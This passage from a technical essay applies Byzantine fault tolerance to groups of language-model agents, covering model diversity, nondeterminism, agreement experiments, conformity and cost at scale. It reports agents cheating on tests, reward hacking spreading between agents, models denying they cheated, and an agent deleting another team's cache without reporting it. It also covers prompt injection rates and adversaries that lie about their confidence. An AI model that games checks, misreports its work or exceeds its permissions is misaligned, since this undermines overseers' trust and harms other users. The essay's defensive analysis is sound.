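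For example, suppose a system has 20 components. Eight are copies of base model A, and B, C and D have four copies each. The rule n > 3f lets the system tolerate any six faults, so a flaw in A defeats it. The designer can instead list two kinds of set:

- all the copies of any one base model, plus any one other component;
- any five components.

No three of these sets cover all 20 components:

| Three sets that may fail | Fewest components left over |
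|---|---|
| All of A, B and C, plus one more each | 1 |
| All of A and B, plus one more each, and any five | 1 |
| All of A plus one more, and two sets of any five | 1 |
| Three sets of any five | 5 |

The system can now survive nine faults if eight of them are the copies of A, but it tolerates only five faults in arbitrary places instead of six. Its users also have to check which base models the matching replies come from. Eight matching replies from the copies of A are not enough to trust the answer, because all eight copies may share a flaw. Six matching replies are enough if at least two come from base models other than the one that supplied the most.

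A system with only three base models, A, B and C, cannot tolerate the failure of a whole model, however many copies of each it runs, because the sets "all of A", "all of B" and "all of C" together cover the system. Tolerating such a failure requires at least four base models. With signatures and a known limit on message delay, agreement requires only that no two of the sets that might fail cover the system, so three base models are enough.

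The limits can also differ between groups. *Byzantine Stable Matching* (2025) considers two groups of equal size, with a separate limit on faults in each. If fewer than a third of one group can be faulty, broadcast is possible even if every member of the other group is. With ten well-protected machines and ten exposed ones, a system could therefore tolerate three faults in the first group and ten in the second.

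In August 2026, Mizrahi and Wattenhofer proved that some lists that satisfy the three-set condition force n components to exchange about n^(1/3) times as much data to agree on a long value as they would if any f of them could fail. For 1,000 components, that is about ten times as much. When any f components may fail, those that hold the value can send it in small coded pieces, because every receiver is sure to get many correct ones. With a general list, the group that holds the value may contain very few components that are certain to be honest, so each piece has to be much larger.

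In synchronous networks, the result applies only to protocols that never fail. Components that accept a negligible risk of error can avoid most of the communication by comparing short fingerprints of their values. In asynchronous networks, fingerprints don't help, but the result applies only if components stop sending messages once they have decided. The proof uses lists built from finite geometry, which are much more complicated than four groups of model copies, so it does not show that a system like the one above would need this much communication.

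### Making replicas differ

Each kind of diversity removes some shared causes and leaves others:

| What differs | Shared faults it can prevent | Shared faults that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and enclaves | A defect or security hole in one product | Every flaw in the model |
| Prompts and inputs | A misleading phrase or document that only some replicas read | Flaws in the weights |
| Architecture | Weaknesses of one design | False beliefs learned from the same data |
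| Training data | Poisoned text in one data set | Errors that both data sets contain |
| Developer | A break-in or bad update at one company | Mistakes that most good models make |

In Nogueira and colleagues' tests, the choice of model mattered much more than the programming language or the prompt. Varying the prompt is easy, but it is a poor substitute for using a different model. However, different models may be less accurate, and the harm from adding weak ones can outweigh the benefit of their diversity.

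If some model families have many more copies than others, operators can give each family one vote. *Hidden Clones* (2026) shows that this can help when errors are more correlated within families than between them. Voting by family has no advantage when the families are the same size. It also relies on family membership being a good predictor of shared errors, and the study of numerical estimates did not find that it was.

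Turkmen and colleagues choose models by their measured errors instead, and on three data sets their method did better than picking the most accurate models. Measuring errors requires questions with known answers, and these ordinary questions don't cover the unusual inputs an attacker looks for. For example, a hidden trigger phrase can make every model trained on the poisoned text fail at once, but it doesn't affect the measured correlation if it never occurs in the test questions.

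If a system can safely stop, its operators can use diverse replicas to detect faults without voting on the answer. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system that ran two different programs and switched the signals to red whenever the programs' outputs differed. This catches every error that only one program makes, but misses any error that both make in the same way.

All of these methods require designers to know what their components share, and suppliers do not always tell them. Kim and colleagues found that Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same wrong answer on 99.87 percent of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public statement linking the two models. A system built on those two models and two others would appear to have the four base models it needs to survive the loss of one, but it might have only three.

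## Groups of language-model agents as replicas

Models can fail together because they learned the same mistakes in training. Language-model agents are also difficult to use as replicas because healthy agents often give different outputs for the same input, and because they change their answers in response to one another's messages.

### Why healthy copies give different answers

State machine replication relies on healthy replicas giving identical replies. Language models normally pick each token (a word or part of a word) at random from the likely candidates, so two healthy copies soon write different text.

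Operators can remove this randomness by setting a model's "temperature" to zero, which makes it always choose the most likely token. In practice the outputs still vary, because computers round after every addition, so the order of additions affects the result. For example, adding 0.1 to 10^20 and then subtracting 10^20 gives 0, but subtracting 10^20 from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. If two tokens are almost equally likely, a rounding difference can change which one the model chooses, and all the text after that point may differ.

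Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) describes a test in which a large Qwen3 model answered the same question about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The answers differed because servers process many users' requests in one batch and the software changes the order of additions to suit the size of the batch, so an answer can depend on how busy the server is.

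With software that kept the order fixed, all 1,000 texts were identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, fixing the order raised the time for 1,000 requests from 26 to 42 seconds. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes adding the method to SGLang, a program for running language models. For SGLang, *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) gives an overhead of about 34 percent, while *IsoMoE* (2026) cites a throughput loss of up to 52 percent for Llama-3 models on H100 GPUs.

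Newer methods try to reduce this overhead or cover more situations. *LLM-42* (2026) generates text the fast way, checks it against a repeatable calculation and redoes any part that differs, so the extra computation is mainly for requests that need identical output. *BlockLock* (2026) keeps the shape of each batch fixed. In one test on two GPUs, its repeated runs always matched, while only 21.8 percent of pairs of runs matched with ordinary padded batches of eight requests.

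Replicas on different kinds of hardware are harder to keep identical. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, ran three models on three types of Nvidia GPU. Depending on the model and the test, between 31 and 100 percent of problems produced different text on at least two of the GPU types. More precise arithmetic reduces the differences but does not eliminate them, because a tenfold reduction in rounding error removes only about nine tenths of the changed tokens. Cooper and colleagues fixed the order of additions in the matrix calculations that make up most of a model's computation. This eliminated the differences in 11 of 12 tests. In the twelfth, one problem still produced different text because of a calculation they had not fixed. They have not yet tested chips from other manufacturers.

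Outputs can also differ for reasons unrelated to arithmetic, such as a change of date in the prompt. One model's standard prompt includes the current date, and when a series of tests ran past midnight, the model gave different text on up to 38 percent of problems. Replicas need identical inputs, and an agent's inputs include the date, its stored notes and its web search results.

Repeatability makes replicas easy to check when they run the same model on the same setup. In tests for *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026), outputs matched bit for bit as long as the hardware, software, number format, batch and division of work among GPUs stayed the same. *DiFR* (2025) points out that a checker with a fixed, repeatable setup can rerun the model and require the outputs to match exactly. This can expose a chip that miscalculates or a machine that an attacker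 has altered. Repeatability does not help when replicas use different models to avoid shared flaws, because different models will write different text however carefully operators control the arithmetic.

### Same meaning, different words

Two agents may recommend the same action in different words, or two different actions that are both safe. According to *Post-Deterministic Distributed Systems* (2026), classical replication forces designers either to reduce the agent to a rigid script or to let it bypass the system's safety mechanisms. *Replicating Belief, Not Bits* (2026) proposes instead that replicas count as consistent if their beliefs are close enough in meaning.

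If a protocol counts votes as matching when answers are close rather than equal, two answers that do not match each other can both win, even when every replica is honest. Suppose an embedding model represents answers as directions, and two answers match if the angle between them is at most 37 degrees. Four honest replicas give answers at 0, 30, 30 and 60 degrees. The answers at 0 and 60 degrees each have three votes, counting their own, because both match the two answers at 30. Three votes are a quorum among four replicas, so either answer can win.

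A stricter limit would prevent this but reject more honest answers. *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents* (2026) describes a system with a limit of 37 degrees (0.65 radians), but honest agents' explanations varied so much that the 90th percentile of the angles was 57 degrees. The paper concludes that no filter on such explanations can work, whether it uses angles, logical entailment or a judging model. It also proves that, for the same guarantee, requiring similar explanations is strictly more demanding than counting verdicts. The similarity test can therefore block decisions that a count of verdicts would justify, but it cannot justify any additional ones.

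It is safer to have agents choose from a fixed list or fill in exact fields, such as an account number and an amount, and to compare only those answers. The agents can still explain their choices in free text, but the protocol does not have to check whether the explanations match.

### Agreeing on a number

*Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) tested whether agents can agree by exchanging messages. Each honest agent starts with a random whole number from 0 to 50. In every round, each agent sends all the others a number and a reason for it, then votes to stop or continue. The game ends when two thirds of the agents vote to stop, or after 50 rounds. The result is valid if all honest agents hold the same number and at least one of them started with it.

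The agents have no reason to prefer one number over another. If nobody lies, a short program could solve the problem in one round by having every agent adopt the lowest number. But in 600 runs without liars, the agents reached valid agreement only 41.6 percent of the time.

| Runs without liars | Valid agreement |
|---|---|
| All runs | 41.6 percent |
| Agents using Qwen3-8B | 15.8 percent |
| Agents using Qwen3-14B | 67.4 percent |
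| Groups of 4 | 46.6 percent |
| Groups of 16 | 33.3 percent |

Most failures were liveness failures, in which the agents ran out of rounds before they agreed. Even when there were no liars, telling the agents in the prompt that liars might be present lowered Qwen3-14B's success rate from 75.4 to 59.1 percent.

Berdoz and colleagues then added one to four liars to groups of eight honest Qwen3-14B agents. Valid agreement became rarer, again mainly because groups ran out of time. The groups seldom settled on an invalid number.

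The liars used only one strategy. They also had to send everyone the same message, and because they could not equivocate, that part of the game was easier than Byzantine agreement. But the game was also harder because the group had to avoid choosing a liar's number. No protocol can guarantee this if nine agents start with nine different numbers and one of them is a liar who otherwise behaves normally. The runs without liars are therefore the clearest evidence of weakness, since the agents often missed an easy solution.

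Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, ran a similar game with a smaller model, Llama-3.2-3B. They used 15 honest agents, so in theory a suitable algorithm could tolerate up to seven liars. At one temperature setting, the honest agents agreed in seven of ten runs with no liars, one of ten with two liars and three of ten with four. With six liars they never agreed, whether they had 10, 20 or 30 rounds.

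Anand and Pappas then had ordinary code remove the f highest and f lowest numbers before each model saw the list, as in the averaging methods described earlier, and the agents agreed in nearly every run. The filter did not have to be set to the exact number of liars. When it was set to handle six, the agents agreed in all ten runs with no liars, all ten with two and all ten with four. These liars always pushed towards the ends of the range, which suits a filter that removes extremes, and nobody had told them about the filter. Anand and Pappas note that a liar who stays within the range of honest values could evade it.

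These failures are consistent with the theory, because n ≥ 3f+1 means that some algorithm can guarantee agreement, and a model given a general instruction to cooperate may not follow such an algorithm. Neither experiment used a model close to the current frontier. The large gap between Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B suggests that stronger models would do better, but even a 99 percent success rate would not be enough for a system that needs agreement every time.

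### Weighting votes by confidence

Other experiments use questions that have a right answer and measure how many agents find it. In *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) report that their method, CP-WBFT, works even when six of seven agents are Byzantine. Each agent first adopts a neighbour's answer if the neighbour's confidence is higher than its own. The group then selects the answer with the highest average confidence. When all the agents could communicate with each other, all seven ended up with the right answer to every question in a mathematics test and a safety test.

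The six faulty agents in these tests were weaker models that answered as well as they could and did not misreport their confidence. Each test had only ten questions, which Zheng and colleagues had selected because stronger models tended to get them right and weaker ones wrong. Choosing the most confident agent therefore mostly meant choosing the stronger model.

The perfect scores also depended on how the researchers measured confidence. They used a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, trained on examples of right and wrong answers. When the agents stated their own confidence instead, 90 percent of the final answers were right in the mathematics test, but only 30 percent in the safety test.

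Zheng and colleagues present their result as exceeding the classical limit of one third, but it does not contradict that limit because it concerns a different problem. In Byzantine agreement, the inputs may be arbitrary, and nothing about a value shows whether an honest component sent it. If the agents can check an answer, they do not need to know whom to trust. Suppose seven agents have to find the prime factors of 8,633, and only one is honest. If it sends 89 × 97 to a user, the user can multiply the numbers and ignore the other six replies.

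Checking answers does not remove the limit when several answers are right. If the task is to write 12 as a product of two numbers, a lying agent can send 3 × 4 to one agent and 2 × 6 to another. Both answers pass the check, so agents that must all use the same one still need an agreement protocol.

### When an agent lies about its confidence

An agent that misreports its confidence can easily defeat a system that relies on stated confidence. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) tested CP-WBFT with an adversary that sent a weak model's answers and always reported a confidence of 1.0. The group had four strong agents, two weak ones and the adversary, all connected to one another. On 30 commonsense questions, the agents' average accuracy fell from 69.0 percent before they exchanged answers to 14.3 percent afterwards.

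Lee and colleagues' own method, Self-Anchored Consensus, ignores what agents say about their confidence. In each of six rounds, every agent does the following:

1. It uses its own model to score each answer it receives, as well as its own answer.
2. It discards up to a fixed number of the lowest-scoring answers, but only those that score below its own.
3. It revises its answer in the light of those that remain, or keeps it if none is better.

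With the same kinds of agents and the same questions, average accuracy was 69.5 percent both before and after the exchange. The table gives results for this test and three mathematics tests, all with seven fully connected agents. The averages include the adversaries' answers.

| Test | Strong model | Adversaries | Accuracy with CP-WBFT | Accuracy with Self-Anchored Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
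| Commonsense | GPT-5 | 1 | 69.0 → 14.3 percent | 69.5 → 69.5 percent |
| MATH | GPT-4o mini | 1 | 52.7 → 42.3 percent | 53.7 → 54.1 percent |
| AIME 2025 | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 1 | 61.9 → 0.0 percent | 61.4 → 58.6 percent |
| HMMT 2025 | GPT-5.6-sol | 3 | 57.1 → 5.7 percent | 57.1 → 53.3 percent |

In these tests, scoring by the receiver mainly prevented harm, and exchanging answers brought little or no benefit. This was clearest in the last test, where all four honest agents started with the right answer to every problem. An immediate majority vote among the seven agents would have been right every time, but after six rounds of Self-Anchored Consensus, the majority of the honest agents was right on 93.3 percent of the problems. With CP-WBFT, it was right on 10.0 percent. The exchange also takes more computation, since seven agents need 91 model calls for six rounds, compared with seven calls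 for one answer each.

Discussion helped in some of Lee and colleagues' other tests. With small open models on the full MATH-500 test, average accuracy rose from 55.7 to 62.1 percent, mostly because the weaker agents improved. The method relies on agents recognising good answers, and an overconfident agent may discard correct ones. The evidence covers only groups of seven or nine agents and one kind of attack. An attacker could instead write a wrong answer designed to earn a high score, or include instructions to the scoring model.

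### Following the crowd

Discussion can also spread errors between agents. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, showed 12 open-weight models the answers of seven peers that had all made the same mistake. On average, the models switched from their own answer to the wrong one in 13.3 percent of trials. When the researchers had the models reason before answering, the figure fell to 6.7 percent.

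Models were more likely to follow peers labelled as members of their own group, such as their model family, even though the answers were equally wrong. They followed these peers in 16.7 percent of trials, compared with 7.6 percent for peers labelled as members of another group. Even the meaningless labels "Group Blue" and "Group Green" had this effect. An attacker who can change how messages are labelled may therefore be able to change an agent's answer without changing the evidence.

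Adding one peer with the right answer did not reliably reduce conformity. In a classic experiment with people, a single correct ally cut conformity from about 32 to 5.5 percent. The model's conformity instead rose to 21.4 percent when the wrong majority came from its own group and the correct ally from the other group. An honest minority in a mixed group of agents may therefore have less influence than its evidence warrants, though reasoning before answering removed most of these group effects.

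Small influences can build up when each agent sees the results of earlier choices. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) adapted an experiment in which people chose among unfamiliar songs. Each agent saw the titles of 48 new songs, read the lyrics of four and decided which of those to recommend. Some agents chose independently. Others were in groups where agents saw how many recommendations each song had already received, and in half of these groups the most popular songs were also listed first. The experiment used 13 models and 168,480 agents in total.

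Seeing the counts moved the agents' recommendations away from their independent choices. When the list was in random order, this shift was about nine times as large as among people, by a standard statistical measure. When popular songs came first, it was about four times as large, and for all 13 models the choices of the first 30 agents predicted a song's later popularity better than its independent appeal did. Each of these groups had 720 agents, so an attacker who controlled the first 30, about 4 percent, might considerably influence the rest.

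Human groups tended to correct themselves, with later choices closer to people's independent preferences than earlier ones in 15 of 16 groups. Groups of agents showed no consistent movement in that direction. Models that reason before answering were less susceptible, and GPT-5 came close to the human level when popular songs came first. The comparison with people is rough because they listened to the songs instead of reading lyrics and could choose how many to sample. Song recommendations also have no right answer, so following others is less clearly a mistake than on a mathematics test.

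Agents readily follow the crowd but often cannot agree on a number. Following the crowd makes each agent somewhat more likely to pick a popular option, whereas exact agreement requires every honest agent to pick the same option and then stop. Conformity can therefore spread an error through most of a group without producing agreement.

Designers can limit herding by collecting every agent's answer before any agent sees another's. The system can then compare these first answers with the ones agents give after discussion. If many agents switch to one answer without new evidence, the later majority deserves less trust than its size suggests.

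### Letting code run the protocol

Chu argues in a survey that classical guarantees do not apply to language-model agents because their behaviour is neither deterministic nor verifiable. This objection is fair for systems in which the models themselves decide what to send, when to change their votes and when to stop. The guarantees require honest components to follow the protocol exactly, and the number games show that prompted models often do not follow any suitable procedure.

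The models do not have to run the protocol themselves. Ordinary code can handle the messages, signatures, vote counts and timeouts, and treat whatever a model writes as an input. The proofs do not restrict how an honest component produces its input. Suppose four machines manage a company's servers. The model on one machine writes a plan, and its code sends the exact text to the others. The four machines use PBFT to agree on that text and its place in the order of commands. Each then carries out the plan with ordinary code, without asking a model to write it again. The model's randomness does not disrupt agreement, because it affects only which text the machines consider. Replicated file systems handle clock readings similarly, because these also differ between machines.

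This separation also limits what an attacker can do by hijacking a model through the text it reads. The model may propose something harmful, but the code still sends the same proposal to everyone. The fault is then a consistent wrong value instead of equivocation, and trimming methods can tolerate this kind of fault with fewer components. The protection is lost if the model can access the code or its signing key. An agent that can run commands on the same machine may be able to access both, so the protocol code needs to run somewhere the agent cannot control.

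The models can still agree on a bad plan. A designer can require the other models to approve each plan first, but they may all make the same errors, and they may follow one another if they see each other's votes. The validity condition rarely applies to free text, because separately written plans are almost never identical. It applies more often when the models choose from a short list, such as "restart the server", "wait" or "call an engineer".

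## What tolerance costs a very large AI system

Ordinary code can run an agreement protocol for language-model agents, but the protocol still adds computation, messages and waiting. For example, a system of 1,000 components spread over the Earth, each able to run the same large model, can tolerate at most 333 Byzantine faults on an ordinary network, because tolerating f faults requires at least 3f+1 components.

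### Computation

In the simplest design, every component carries out every request. If one run of the model costs a cent, each request costs $10.

Yin, Martin and colleagues (2003), in *Separating Agreement from Execution for Byzantine Fault Tolerant Services*, pointed out that replicas do two jobs with different requirements. Putting requests in order takes 3f+1 components. These produce a certificate of the order that any machine can verify, so the machines that carry out the requests don't need to reach agreement themselves. They need only an honest majority, which means 2f+1 replicas, and a user accepts a result after f+1 matching replies. In the example, all 1,000 components help to order requests but only 667 run the model, which cuts the price by about a third, to $6.67. Ordering adds little to that price because it costs far less than running a large model.

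Wood, Singh and colleagues (2011), in *ZZ and the Art of Practical BFT Execution*, went further by starting with only f+1 executing replicas, here 334. If all their replies match, the result is right and costs $3.34. If the replies differ, the system starts more replicas. One wrong reply is enough to trigger this, and if a fifth of all components were corrupt, a random 334 would include about 67 corrupt ones. The method therefore saves money only while faulty components behave correctly or operators remove the ones they catch.

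Replication also makes secrets harder to keep. As Yin and colleagues note, an attacker who wants to read confidential data needs to break into only the weakest replica. If each replica independently has a 1 percent chance of leaking, the chance that at least one of 667 leaks is 99.9 percent. They propose a grid of filter machines that block any reply without enough support from the executing replicas. Tolerating h faulty filters takes (h+1)² filters, which they say is provably the minimum. The grid therefore needs four filters to tolerate one fault and 111,556 to tolerate 333.

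### Messages and delay

In a system of 1,000 components, of which up to f = 333 may be faulty, the Dolev–Reischuk bound requires honest components to send more than (f/2)² messages, or about 28,000, in at least one run. One exchange in which every component sends a message to every other takes 999,000 messages, and PBFT needs two such exchanges. HotStuff routes votes through a leader and needs only 6,993 messages when nothing fails. This is below 28,000 because the bound applies to the worst run.

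Light takes 67 milliseconds to travel along the Earth's surface between opposite points, or about 100 milliseconds in optical fibre. To tolerate f = 333 faulty parts, a deterministic synchronous protocol may need f+1 = 334 rounds, which take 22 seconds at 67 milliseconds per round. PBFT needs three message delays, or 0.2 seconds, when the primary is honest and the network delivers messages promptly.

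| Cost of one decision | 1,000 components, f = 333 | 1,000,000 components, f = 333,333 |
|---|---|---|
| Model runs, everyone executes | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Model runs, 2f+1 execute | 667 | 666,667 |
| Model runs, f+1 execute and all match | 334 | 333,334 |
| Minimum messages in the worst run | 28,000 | 28 billion |
| One all-to-all exchange | 999,000 | 1 trillion |
| HotStuff without faults | 6,993 | 7 million |
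| f+1 rounds at the speed of light | 22 seconds | 6.2 hours |
| Three message delays at the speed of light | 0.2 seconds | 0.2 seconds |

The last row makes the larger system look better than it is, because components also have to process the messages they receive. If checking a message takes 10 microseconds, each component in the smaller system needs 20 milliseconds to check the 2,000 or so messages it receives for one PBFT decision. In the larger system, each component receives two million messages and needs 20 seconds.

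Many components may not need the outcome straight away. Lewis-Pye defines "extractable" agreement, in which the honest components together hold enough signed messages to prove the outcome, even if no single one can work it out yet. With signatures, a synchronous network and f a little below n/3, this requires sending only on the order of f log f bits. Extractable agreement would suit a log that auditors consult occasionally.

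### Committees

If the designers of a million-component system are confident that at most 333 components will ever be corrupt, they don't need to make it tolerate 333,333 faults. Any 1,000 components can form a permanent committee, reach agreement and send the result to the rest, which accept the majority result. Lewis-Pye describes this construction for any f below n/2. Sending the result takes about a billion messages, a thousandth of the number needed for every component to message every other. Targeting the committee doesn't help an attacker, because 333 corrupt members are too few to mislead it.

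A random committee can be much smaller than the number of corrupt components. Suppose 20 percent of all components are corrupt, and the system draws c members at random. The probability that at least a third of them are corrupt is at most exp(−0.0487c), which is about 1 in 130 for 100 members and 1 in 17,000 for 200. The bound does not depend on n, so a committee that is large enough for 1,000 components is also large enough for a million. It depends heavily on the share of corrupt components, however:

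| Corrupt share of the whole system | Members needed for a risk of at most one in a billion |
|---|---|
| 10 percent | 103 |
| 20 percent | 426 |
| 25 percent | 1,193 |
| 30 percent | About 8,000 |

A risk of one in a billion per committee adds up when a system draws many committees. A system that draws a new one every second draws 31.5 million a year, so the bound allows a 3 percent chance of at least one bad committee in a year. Reducing that yearly chance to one in a million takes 638 members per committee instead of 426.

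These figures assume that the attacker chooses which components to corrupt before the committee is drawn. An adaptive adversary can wait for the list of 426 members and corrupt 142 of them, which is 0.014 percent of a million components. Some blockchains therefore use a secret lottery. Each component uses its private key to compute a random number that shows whether it has won a seat, and reveals the proof only when it sends its message. If each member sends only one message and a new committee handles the next step, corrupting a member after it has sent its message is too late. Dufay and colleagues cite an asynchronous protocol that uses such verifiable random numbers and whose communication grows only slightly faster than n, though it has a negligible chance of failing. The lottery does not protect against an attacker who can corrupt a sender and delete its message before it arrives.

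The random draw of committee members has to be fair. If a faulty component can influence the random numbers and redraw after an unfavorable result, a million attempts can make a bad committee up to a million times more likely. Even a fair draw doesn't help against a flaw that 40 percent of the components share, because most committees, whatever their size, will contain too many faulty members.

### Hierarchies

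Dividing the 1,000 components into 100 groups of ten also saves messages. Each group agrees internally, and a representative sends its decision, signed by seven members, to the other 99 representatives. One exchange at each level takes 9,000 + 9,900 = 18,900 messages instead of 999,000. A faulty representative can withhold its group's decision but cannot forge seven signatures.

A group of ten tolerates three faulty members. If an attacker controls four, it can divide the six honest members into two sets of three and add its own four signatures to those of each set. The group has then signed two contradictory decisions, which the attacker can send to different places.

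If every group votes on the same question, the top level tolerates 33 bad groups, so an attacker must corrupt 34. That takes four components in each group, and these 136 well-placed components defeat a system that could tolerate 333 without the hierarchy. More levels make this worse, as they did for von Neumann's layers of majority gates. With three levels of ten, 64 corrupt components are enough. With a million components and six levels, 4,096 (0.4 percent) are enough.

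Hierarchies usually divide the work, which makes them weaker still. If one group handles payments, four corrupt components in that group, out of 1,000 in the whole system, can control the payments. If one group gives orders to the rest, four corrupt components in it can control everything. Assigning components to groups at random prevents an attacker from filling a chosen group, but some small groups will still get too many corrupt members by chance. With 20 percent of components corrupt, about 12 of the 100 groups would have at least four corrupt members. This is harmless if all the groups vote on the same question, but if each group has its own job, the attacker controls about 12 of those jobs.

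Operators also have good reason not to assign groups at random, because a group in one data centre can agree within a millisecond or two, while a group spread around the world takes a fifth of a second. But components in one building often share an administrator, a type of chip and a model, so one break-in or flaw is likely to affect the whole group.

### Agreeing only on what cannot be undone

An action that operators can reverse does not need agreement among 1,000 components. Suppose the system takes a million actions a day and one in 1,000 is irreversible. Using PBFT for every action would take two trillion messages a day, while using it only for the irreversible ones would take two billion. Irreversible actions can also often wait a few seconds for agreement.

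Some evidence suggests that the most serious failures are a small minority. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 incidents that users of AI agents reported in public posts. A language model rated 3.4 percent of them as causing irreversible or critical harm and 79 percent as negligible or minor. Nobody has verified the reports, and because they cover only failures, they do not show how many ordinary actions are irreversible.

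It is difficult to tell the two kinds of action apart. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared cache. It deleted 9,100 megabytes that another team was still using, and reported nothing. Deleting cached files normally looks routine, and an agent under an attacker's control will also describe a harmful action as routine. The system therefore cannot let the agent classify its own actions. Code at the point of action has to enforce the classification. For example, a storage server can refuse permanent deletions without a certificate from enough components.

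Small reversible actions can also add up to a loss that can't be reversed. A bank can reverse one wrong transfer, but perhaps not 10,000 transfers to accounts that the thief has since emptied. The system can guard against this by limiting the total that a component may move before the others must approve. A leak of information can't be undone, so sending data outside the system belongs on the irreversible list even when a single message looks harmless.

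### Checking instead of voting

Voting takes a lot of computation because many components repeat the same work. If a small trusted program can check the result, a single untrusted component can do the work instead.

One example is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. An AI found the proof, and Levent Alpöge released it on 20 November 2026 as 17 million lines of Lean code. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct the next day. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that one independent checker accepted the entire proof in under 28 minutes. Because the proof could be checked, no second AI had to find it again, and it didn't matter whether the first was honest. A vote that tolerated 333 faulty components (f = 333)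 would have required matching proofs from at least 334 components.

Everything then depends on the checker. Lean accepts a proof only if its kernel, a small core program, accepts every step. Breitner (2026) recounts in *Riemann con leche* that people found very few serious bugs in the kernel for years, until AI models became good at finding them in 2026 and a short spike of discoveries followed. The Lean community responded with more checkers, of which there are now 36, and with checkers that have machine-checked proofs of their own correctness. Breitner has not seen an AI agent exploit a bug in Lean without being asked to.

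Using several proof checkers is a form of N-version programming, but every checker must accept the proof, not just a majority. A false proof therefore passes only if every checker wrongly accepts it. A broken checker can reject a valid proof, but people can then investigate, because the theorem isn't needed immediately.

A checker also cannot verify that the statement is the one people care about. For the Riemann hypothesis, the communities relied on a formal statement that experts had already vetted, and used two separate tools to confirm that Alpöge's library proved exactly that statement.

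Most work has no such checker. No program can confirm that a diagnosis is right, a business plan is wise, a summary leaves out nothing important, or a negotiation served the client well. Software can be partly checked. A proof can show that code meets a formal specification, but few programs have a complete specification, and tests cover only the cases that somebody thought of.

Partial checks make cheating easier. In hacking exercises, an agent usually proves success by submitting a secret string, but it may have found the string online instead of breaking into anything. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, audited 1,518 runs by 22 models and found cheating in 37.1 percent of those that passed under ordinary instructions. Excluding those cases lowered the average pass rate from 41.5 percent to 26.1 percent. A correct string was therefore weak evidence of hacking skill, even though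 the check verified strings perfectly.

### Choosing f

These numbers depend on f, the maximum number of faulty components the designer assumes. In the example, lowering f from 333 to 100 would let 301 components do the ordering and 201 run the model, and would cut an all-to-all exchange from 999,000 messages to 90,300. These savings give designers a strong incentive to assume fewer faults, but the protocol does not detect when that assumption is wrong.

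The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks in 25 test scenarios. 东方财富网's *AI 作弊率测试出炉* (2026) reports the highest and lowest results for cheating and for prompt injection (hijacking an agent through hidden instructions). *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026) gives the UK AI Security Institute's results for five models on hacking tasks.

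| Fault measured | Lowest rate | Highest rate | Equivalent per 1,000 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating, Gray Swan | 0.8 percent (GPT-6.2 Astra) | 62.8 percent (Gemini 3.8 Flash) | 8 to 628 |
| Prompt injection, Gray Swan | 2.3 percent (Gemini 4 Argon) | 94.3 percent (Nemotron 3.5 Super VL) | 23 to 943 |
| Cheating, UK institute | 7.8 percent (Claude Mythos Preview) | 14.1 percent (GPT-5.4) | 78 to 141 |

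Tolerating f = 333 faulty parts looks like more than enough with some of these models and far too few with others. The models' ranking also depends on the type of fault. Google's newest models were among the best at resisting prompt injection, but they cheated more often than the leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

Even for one model and one fault, the estimates are rough. Faisal reports a measured cheating rate of 4.1 percent for Claude Opus 5.5, with a confidence interval of 1.2 to 7.8 percent. The rate also depends on the wording of the instructions. The strictest instructions in Kouremetis's study reduced cheating from 33.0 to 8.5 percent. Operators cannot rely on asking the agents whether they cheated, because most of the models in the UK tests would not admit it, according to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026).

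These are test scenarios, so the rates may differ greatly from those in real use. An average also doesn't show whether copies cheat together. A model that always cheats in one scenario out of 25 and never in the others averages 4 percent, but when that scenario comes up, all 1,000 copies cheat.

The number of faults can also grow while the system runs. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied 20,111 agents built on six frontier models. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. Rejecting the cheat was a weak defence, since 34 percent of agents still cheated after seeing an AI reviewer reject one. Cheating also carried over to new problems, where 70 percent of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32 percent of those that had seen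 an empty record. A fault rate measured on isolated agents is therefore too low for agents that read one another's work, and a committee that had few enough faulty members when the system selected it may have too many once its members communicate.

Deliberate attacks need a separate estimate, based on how many components one stolen password, poisoned document or bad update can compromise. If one administrator controls 400 components, f = 333 does not cover an attacker taking over that administrator's account.

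Designers can set different fault limits for safety and liveness. Suppose a quorum is 801 of the 1,000 components instead of 667. Any two quorums then share at least 602 members, so two conflicting decisions cannot both pass with up to 601 faulty components. But 200 silent components are enough to stop the system. This suits decisions that can wait, where a wrong action is much worse than none. Users must also wait for 602 matching replies before they trust a result.

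### Safe AI from modules that check one another

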